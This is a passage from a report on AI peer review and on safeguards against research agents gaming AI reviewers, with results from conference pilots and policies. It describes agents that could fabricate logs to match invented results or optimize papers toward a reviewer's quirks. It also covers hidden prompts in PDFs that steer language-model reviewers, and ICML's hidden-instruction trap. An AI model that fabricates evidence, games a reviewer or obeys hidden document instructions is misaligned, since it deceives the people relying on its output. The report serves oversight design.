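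Yue and colleagues tested FactReview on 300 papers, 52 of them AI-generated. Of the claims that annotators had judged flawed or questionable, it wrongly marked 6.8% as supported, compared with 15.3% for Codex. The literature search contributed most; removing it reduced the share of problems found by 14.6 percentage points. Running code contributed less, partly because only 28 papers had code and only eight of those produced a usable result. A review cost $3.20 on average, or $14.40 if an experiment ran to completion. That is many times the price of an ordinary AI review, but far less than the $1,120 each FARS paper cost to produce.

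*ProReviewer*, which reads only the manuscript and no code, found 27% of the errors in Dycke and Gurevych's faulty papers, compared with 21% for the best of the other systems tested.

An agent could pass code checks by producing records that match its invented results. Luo and colleagues warn that their method may miss misconduct that never appears in the logs, and Shen and colleagues did not try to model deliberate deception. The computing environment should therefore write the logs, including those of failed runs, and the agent should not be able to edit them. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a design where authors' declarations help the checker find the right code and plan its runs. A similar rule could require a research agent to declare the code behind every table.

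### Letting an integrity flag block acceptance

A reviewer can find a fault and still recommend the paper, as o3 sometimes did in BadScientist. Prompting the reviewers to look for fabrication did not solve this problem, and averaging ratings makes it worse. If integrity is one of seven equally weighted ratings, dropping it from 8 to 1 lowers the average by only one point, which a few small gains in other ratings could cancel. A blocking rule would prevent a paper from being accepted while a flag is unresolved, whatever its scores.

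FactReview provides indirect evidence for such a rule. In its system, a language model judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient, and a program then applies fixed rules to decide whether the claim is supported. When Yue and colleagues let the model make the final decision instead, using the same evidence and written rules, the share of bad claims marked as supported rose from 6.8% to 12.4%. The test covered single claims, not the acceptance of whole papers.

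A stricter rule also rejects more good work. FactReview's lenient setting requires at least one of the checks that apply to a claim to find sufficient support, and its moderate setting requires at least two thirds of them to do so. Moving from lenient to moderate reduced the share of bad claims marked as supported from 10.4% to 6.8%, but also reduced the share of sound claims recognized from 84.7% to 77.6%.

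False alarms become more common as an operator adds checks. If the checks' errors were independent, a project with none of the four faults would pass all four checks only 23% of the time (0.58 × 0.78 × 0.71 × 0.73), given the false positive rates in the table above. A rule that rejected every flagged paper would then discard about 77% of papers without these faults. Operators should therefore hold a flagged paper until a person or a repeated experiment has shown whether the fault is real.

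An agent rewarded for avoiding flags could learn to make claims that nobody can check, or to leave out the files needed to check them, so missing evidence should also hold a paper back. This rule is harsh on outside authors, who may be unable to share their data, but an operator can require its own agent to keep all its files.

### Keeping a reviewer outside the loop

A held-out reviewer scores the agent's papers but never affects which papers the operator keeps, what the agent revises or how it trains. Its scores can reveal when the agent has learned the peculiarities of the reviewer that does affect those things, as Claude's scores did in Goel and colleagues' work on research plans. *ProReviewer* used one model as a judge during training, then used three other models and people to evaluate the finished reviewer.

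An AI model is a weak choice for a held-out reviewer because AI reviewers tend to agree with one another more than with people. If the held-out score stalls while the main score rises, the operator has good reason to suspect gaming. If both rise, the agent may have improved, or it may have found something that both models overrate.

Using a held-out reviewer requires one more set of reviews, and the reviewer becomes less useful each time the operator acts on its scores. Someone who trains ten versions of an agent and keeps the one that the held-out reviewer prefers is optimizing the agent against that reviewer. The operator should consult it rarely and decide beforehand what result would end the run.

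### Deciding when to stop

None of these studies shows how well the safeguards work against an agent that adapts to them. The tests of pairwise review used ordinary conference papers or chatbot answers. The tests of code and log checks used papers that nobody had optimized against the checker, although some had faults inserted by hand. The tests of style removal did include manipulated text, but *Turning Bias into Bugs* created its manipulated answers before applying the defence. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to test AI reviewers against deliberate manipulation before using them. An operator can do the same by letting an agent optimize against the complete system for a few rounds and then asking people to read the results.

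People should also read a random sample of papers at every stage of a real run, such as after each round of training or each increase in the number of drafts. The sample has to come from everything the agent writes, not from its best papers. To estimate an average human score to within *E* points with 95% confidence, an operator needs about

*n* = (1.96σ / *E*)²

papers, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If σ is 1.5, which is an assumption, and *E* is 0.5, *n* is about 35.

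Estimating the average score takes only one reader per paper. Huang and Zhou estimate that real differences between papers account for about a third of the variance in single ICLR scores. If so, one review each of 70 papers would give the average to within 0.35 points, compared with 0.40 for two reviews each of 35 papers.

The operator should stop when the average AI score has risen since the last stage but the average human score has not. With 35 papers at each stage, the margin of error on the change in human scores is about 0.7 points. If quality has really risen by half a point, the human average will still fail to rise about 8% of the time, and the operator will stop too early. Seventy papers per stage would reduce this to about 2%.

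Even if quality has not changed, the human average will rise half the time by chance. But the averages of three samples of equally good papers will rise twice in a row only one time in six. So if the AI score keeps rising, the rule will end such a run within two stages about five times in six.

Readers should not know which stage a paper comes from or how the AI reviewer rated it. Each batch should include some papers from the first stage so that the operator can tell whether the readers have become stricter. Readers also need the code and logs, because people reward polish too and cannot spot invented results from the manuscript alone if those results are consistent.

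Human review is the safeguard that takes the most time. In Yue and colleagues' study, an unaided review took 95.6 minutes on average, so 35 reviews would take about 56 hours. Reviewers who had a FactReview report finished in 24.8 minutes and found 9.4 problems per paper instead of 5.6. But readers who rely on an AI report may repeat its mistakes. One scientist in Kim and colleagues' study checked whether an AI reviewer's criticism of some code was right by asking Claude Opus 4.6. Readers can avoid repeating a report's mistakes by recording a score before they open it, then using the report to look for faults they missed.

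When the rule ends a run, the operator should go back to the last version of the agent whose human scores rose. The operator should not use human scores to train the agent or choose its papers, because the scores would then become another target.

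## Running AI reviewers at conferences and making rules for them

The safeguards described so far assume that one operator runs both the research agent and its reviewer, and can stop using a score that has become a target. Authors who submit to a conference can't do that. If a conference uses AI reviews, everyone who submits a paper has a reason to write what an AI reviewer scores highly, and an author who refuses may lose out to others. Someone who runs a research agent has the same incentive and can produce many more papers.

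Conferences are considering AI reviewers because they are running short of human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that AAAI, a large general AI conference, received more than 30,000 initial submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. It recruited over 28,000 people to review them and oversee the process. In a statistics blog post, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Jessica cites reports that the latest ACL reviewing cycle drew over 17,000 submissions, up from about 10,000 in the previous cycle.

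### Tools that comment without judging

The earliest official trials gave AI a minor role. NeurIPS 2024 tested an assistant that helped authors with the checklist about their own papers. Baumann and colleagues describe the result as helpful but gameable. The assistant did not decide on papers, so authors gained little by gaming it. They would have a strong reason to try if a conference made the same check a condition of acceptance.

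In a trial at ICLR 2025, AI commented on the reviews instead of the papers. Nitya Thakkar, who worked on the trial, described it at the NeurIPS session on AI in peer review. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked for vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks, then sent the reviewer private suggestions, which the reviewer could ignore. The study covered more than 20,000 reviews, and the organizers chose at random which ones received feedback.

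Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, compared with about 10% of the control group. Reviewers who revised adopted about two thirds of the agent's suggestions, according to an automated count that agreed with human labels 92% of the time. Human evaluators preferred the revised reviews.

The feedback had no statistically significant effect on acceptance rates, which is reassuring if the aim is clearer reviews. But the trial also provides little evidence about gaming, since authors had almost nothing to gain by writing for this agent.

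### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

In the AAAI-26 pilot, each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review in the main track received one AI review, labelled as such, alongside at least two human reviews. The AI review gave no score or recommendation and did not replace a human reviewer, but the senior committee members who decided which papers advanced to the second phase could read it.

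The system examined each paper in five stages covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run code to check mathematics and search the web for related work. The system then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. Reviewing the whole batch took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

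Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors, reviewers and senior committee members and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria.

| Criterion | AI average minus human average |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raises points not considered before | +0.61 |
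| Suggests improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggests improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Is thorough | +0.48 |
| Avoids wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoids technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Avoids overemphasizing minor issues | −0.38 |

Of those who answered questions about the AI reviews, 53.9% found them useful and 20.2% did not, while 61.5% expected AI reviews to be useful in future.

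These are good results for a first attempt at this scale, but several features of the survey probably favoured the AI. Participation was voluntary, and authors submitted only 575 responses about AI reviews, compared with 2,500 about human ones. The AI reviews came without a score, so authors could not be put off by a low one. In an earlier experiment that Nihar Shah described at the NeurIPS session, authors rated favourable reviews more highly. At AAAI, authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, although authors found the AI reviews more thorough whether their papers were accepted or rejected. Length may also have helped. Respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long, but Shah's team had found that useless padding raises ratings.

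The written comments were more critical of the AI's overall judgment. The most common complaint was that the AI assessed novelty, significance and impact poorly. Some respondents also worried that authors would optimize papers for the AI reviewer instead of for scientific quality.

The pilot gave authors only a weak incentive to tailor papers to the AI reviewer. Among committee members, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. People may underestimate how much a review influences them, and the survey did not compare decisions made with and without AI reviews. Still, a favorable AI review probably helped a paper much less than an extra point on a score would have.

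Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors that a language model had planted in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system found 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. It did worst on errors about a paper's significance, finding 44.8%. The stage designed for those errors had found 53.2%, so the system lost some of them when it compiled the final review. Operators who build reviewers in stages should check for the same loss.

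Before the pilot, AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) said that the developers were testing the system against adversarial inputs in papers. But neither the survey nor the benchmark of planted errors measures whether polishing a paper would have earned it a more favorable review.

### Trials under way in 2026

NeurIPS 2026 is running an experiment that compares reviewing with and without AI help. It randomly assigns each participating reviewer's papers to one of three conditions. In the first, the reviewer works unaided. In the second, the reviewer can freely consult a language model through the conference's website. In the third, the website gives more structured guidance for consulting the model. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing the condition. Only reviewers and authors who consent take part, and the system logs everything that reviewers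 ask the model.

This design is stronger than the AAAI survey because it uses random assignment, has the same reviewers work under different conditions, and keeps the judges from knowing which reviews had AI help. It should show whether AI help improves reviews, as judged by area chairs. It won't show whether polished text sways assisted reviewers more than unassisted ones unless the organizers also compare scores for different versions of a paper.

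EMNLP, a conference on language processing, is trying AI reviews that authors can opt in to. In its *Call for Main Conference Papers*, EMNLP promises that these reviews will not inform any part of the decision process. The organizers want authors' opinions of the reviews. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026), the accompanying study compares the usefulness and factual accuracy of reviews from AI tools. Because the reviews don't affect decisions, authors have no reason to game them, so the trial cannot show how authors would behave if the reviews counted. Neither NeurIPS nor EMNLP appears to have published results by early October 2026.

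ICML 2026 offered AI feedback to authors instead. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, describes a Google tool that commented on papers before the submission deadline. Reviewers and organizers could not see its comments. This seems a sensible use of AI, because authors can fix real mistakes and the conference does not rely on the tool to judge papers. But if a conference later used the same tool to review papers, authors would already have practised on it.

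### How much reviewing AI already does

Many reviewers use AI whether or not the conference is running a trial of it. In the best-known estimate, Pangram classed 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) relays a report in *Nature* that reviewers had two weeks to assess five papers each, and that ICLR's senior programme chair acknowledged the pressure this put on them.

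The label's reliability depends on how the reviewer used AI. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram on human reviews from 2017 or earlier, written before ChatGPT existed, and on AI versions made for the study. Pangram recognized 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews and flagged none of the human ones, although the human reviews may have been in its training data. Of the human reviews that a model had only polished, Pangram classed 3.1% as AI-generated.

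Polishing alone therefore cannot explain the ICLR count. Even if reviewers had used a model to polish every review that was not fully AI-generated, the two rates would imply that about 14,200 reviews, or 19%, were fully AI-generated, not far below Pangram's figure.

The larger uncertainty is about reviewers who write down their main points and have a model expand them into a review. Saha and colleagues created such reviews, which were about four times as long as the human-written points they started from. They warn that detectors often class such mixed reviews as fully AI-generated. The 21% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many ICLR reviews contained mostly AI-written text, but the share in which AI also supplied the judgment could be much lower. ICLR 2026 also allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it, so the 21% is not a count of violations.

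A detector can be accurate enough to estimate the share of AI-written reviews at a conference but make too many errors to justify punishing individual reviewers. NeurIPS 2025 had over 75,000 reviews. If reviewers had written all of them and used AI only for polishing, a 3% error rate would have produced about 2,250 false accusations. Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences cannot currently enforce a rule that allows polishing but forbids AI-written content.

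ICLR has a partial workaround for this problem in its 2027 round. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses AI to generate or edit part of a review to also submit their original assessment and their exchanges with the model. Using AI to write the original assessment counts as misrepresentation. The organizers can then run a detector on text that should contain no AI writing, which is the case where Pangram did best, and compare the original with the final review. Reviewers who don't disclose their AI use avoid this comparison, so the rule still depends partly on honesty.

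AI may also influence area chairs, who weigh the reviews. Sharma and colleagues found that, among papers with equal review scores, area chairs' reports written with AI help recommended acceptance more often than other reports did. Area chairs choose whether to use AI, so the difference may reflect which chairs use it or which papers they handle.

### What each venue allows

The table gives the main rules on AI at five venues as of autumn 2026. Desk rejection means the organizers reject a paper without completing its review.

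| Venue | What reviewers may do with AI | What authors may not do | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | Get limited help with writing, if they disclose it and submit their own original assessment | Submit falsehoods or plagiarism produced by AI | Reviewers may lose all their papers or face limits on future submissions; authors risk desk rejection |
| ICML 2026 | Policy A: nothing. Policy B: understand the paper, find related work and polish the review | Hide prompts in a paper | Desk rejection, including of a reviewer's own papers |
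| NeurIPS 2026 | Do background research, without uploading the paper to a chatbot | In the position paper track, use AI substantially to write the text | Desk rejection of position papers |
| EMNLP 2026 | Paraphrase, correct grammar and proofread | Submit entirely AI-generated papers or made-up citations | Desk rejection and possible exclusion from EMNLP 2026 and 2027 |
| AAAI-27 | Unclear | Use AI without documenting its role | Unclear for AI use |

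The severe penalties that AAAI (2026) announced for its 2027 conference are for collusion between people. Authors who arrange to review one another's papers favourably risk penalties from desk rejection to a multi-year ban. AAAI's matching algorithm also avoids assigning two people to each other's papers where possible, and the organizers will check the scores in any such pairs that remain. The documentation requirement in the table comes from AAAI's standing policy on publications, which also bars AI systems from being authors.

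ICML's two policies are a compromise between people who want no AI in reviewing and people who already rely on it. Authors can insist on reviewers who follow the stricter Policy A if they are willing to follow it when they review. Even under the more permissive Policy B, reviewers may not ask a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses or have it suggest questions for the authors. ICML reserved the right to assign some reviewers to a policy at random to see whether the two groups score papers differently. If published, the results could show how much permitted AI use affects scores.

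ICLR and ICML also differ in how they define the offence of hiding a prompt. ICML 2026 bans the prompt itself, while ICLR's 2026 policy treats a hidden prompt as collusion if it results in a positive AI-written review. An author could therefore argue that a prompt that failed was not collusion under ICLR's policy, although ICLR may have other grounds for punishing it. ICML's rule is easier to apply because the organizers only need to find the prompt.

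### How ICML caught reviewers who broke a promise

ICML enforced Policy A with hidden text of its own. For each submission, the organizers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added an invisible instruction to the PDF for any language model to use both in its review. The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the form would usually submit both phrases without noticing.

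The organizers found the phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. A person checked every case. ICML deleted the reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the 398 authors responsible for reviewing in return for those submissions had broken the rule.

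These phrases are much better evidence against an individual than a detector's result based on writing style. ICML calculates that the chance of wrongly flagging even one review was 0.0001. The phrases show that a model read the file and contributed to the review, but not how much it wrote. ICML says it is not judging the reviews' quality or the reviewers' intentions.

The method catches only careless reviewers. Anyone who knew about the instruction could remove it, and it was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. A reviewer could also rewrite the model's answer. The 795 reviews are therefore a minimum, and perhaps a small fraction of the real number. ICML did enforce the two-policy system against hundreds of people, so Baumann and colleagues go too far in calling it impossible to enforce, but a determined reviewer could probably still evade it.

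In ICML's tests before the deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. Text that people cannot see could therefore still steer reviews in 2026, although a model might be more likely to refuse a hidden request for praise.

NeurIPS 2026 adopted a similar method and met more public resistance. The Transmitter quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, who argues that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. He also objected on practical grounds, because the hidden text became visible when he converted papers to Word, as he sometimes does. He at first rejected one paper because he thought its authors had added the text, then withdrew the rejection after finding hidden text in a second paper. The organizers say they have told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalize the papers, but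 this doesn't help authors whose reviewers never asked.

Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. A person might well write the phrases that The Transmitter reports, such as "The claims of the paper". If NeurIPS looks for the same ordinary phrases in every paper, a match is weaker evidence than at ICML, where each paper had its own random pair of phrases. The NeurIPS organizers have declined to give details because that would make the method less effective.

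Shah, who led the effort at ICML, says researchers there overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of reviewers pasting in AI text. The trap is easier to defend because ICML's reviewers had explicitly accepted the no-AI rule, and none of those assigned to it had strongly preferred the other policy. The penalty is harder to defend for co-authors on the rejected papers, who lost their submissions even if they had followed the rules themselves.

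### Why AI rewriting remains within the rules

None of this stops an author from having AI rewrite a paper to please an AI reviewer. ICML 2026 allowed authors to use language models for writing, and EMNLP 2026 explicitly permits AI writing assistance. Baumann and colleagues point out that authors can launder a paper without breaking any conference policy, and can even openly acknowledge using AI to improve the writing.

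Hidden prompts are easier to ban than rewritten abstracts because their wording usually reveals the author's intent. A rewritten abstract is ordinary text, and an author could make the same edit for clarity, for a higher AI score, or for both. To enforce a ban on writing for AI reviewers, organizers would therefore have to prove the author's motive, which they have little hope of doing. A ban on all AI rewriting would be easier to state but would take away a useful tool from researchers who write in a second language.

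Existing rules cover the worst cases. If a rewriting model invents a result, as happened in some laundered papers, the authors are responsible for the falsehood, and ICLR treats a substantial falsehood produced by AI as a violation of its code of ethics. ICLR also said it would reject 2026 submissions with extensive, undisclosed AI use, so an author who submitted a laundered paper would at least have had to disclose that AI rewrote it. That disclosure would have lowered an AI reviewer's score only if the reviewer took it into account.

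The position paper track at NeurIPS 2026 is an exception to Baumann and colleagues' claim. It rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, for substantial AI use. According to Saha and colleagues, the organizers ran Pangram on short passages, targeted papers in which at least half of the passages looked AI-generated, and also considered the authors' own declarations. This threshold makes a false accusation less likely than for a single short review, unless an author's natural style misleads the detector throughout the paper. Rewriting a whole paper with AI would be risky in that track, though an AI-rewritten abstract alone would probably go unnoticed.

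### The case for AI review, and the case against

The shortage of reviewers is the main argument for using AI. Overworked people write worse reviews, and Jessica argues that noisier reviewing attracts more sloppy papers, because their authors might get lucky. AI reviews are cheap, and the AAAI respondents valued them most for finding technical errors. If AI made decisions less random, it could weaken the incentive to submit poor work.

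A predictable reviewer also lets authors test their papers on a similar system and revise them before submitting. Biswas and colleagues have published the prompts for each stage of the AAAI system, which helps researchers examine it but also helps authors imitate it. At under $1 a review, an author could run ten rounds of revision for less than $10, and a research agent could do so for every paper it writes. Keeping the prompts secret would offer limited protection, because rewrites that raise one model's scores often raise other models' scores too. An AI reviewer could therefore make decisions less random and still favour authors who revise their papers this way.

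Support among researchers is also less clear than the AAAI survey suggests. Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews. Both results can be true, because researchers may find a review useful without wanting the conference to provide it, and the AAAI respondents had chosen to comment on a system they had just seen. Many AAAI respondents also objected on principle, saying that AI undermines the trust and human effort that give peer review its value. Others feared that reviewers would lose their skills.

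Conferences and journals could also manage the reviewing workload without AI. Jessica reports that *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal that now receives 500 submissions every 19 days instead of every 60, will limit how many papers each author can submit. ICLR found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. It desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate, though many were excellent. Asking more of the authors who add to the workload would ease the reviewer shortage without creating a new score to optimize.

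Baumann and colleagues argue that an AI reviewer should be hard to game before a conference uses it. Jessica disagrees with waiting for a set of signals that nobody can game, because any automated policy that directs reviewers' attention will change what authors do. She wants developers to state what they assume about each signal and which side effects they are willing to accept. The two positions are closer than they seem, since Baumann and colleagues ask only that a system not be trivially manipulable. An AI reviewer that raises a paper's score by half a point after a $0.25 rewrite does not meet that standard.

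Jessica also separates checks for basic integrity problems, such as fake citations or missing code, from attempts to judge scientific quality by signals such as statistical significance. Conferences have better reason to automate the integrity checks, because an author who passes one by replacing fake citations with real and relevant ones has done what the conference wanted. Authors may respond to automated quality judgments by learning which phrases sound rigorous, which doesn't improve the paper.

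A conference could afford to run the rewriting test on its own AI reviewer before relying on it. Rewriting 1,000 published papers at $0.25 each and reviewing both versions at no more than $1 a review would cost at most $2,250. AAAI's AI reviews have no score, so people would have to judge which of each paper's two reviews was more favourable, without knowing which was for the rewritten version.
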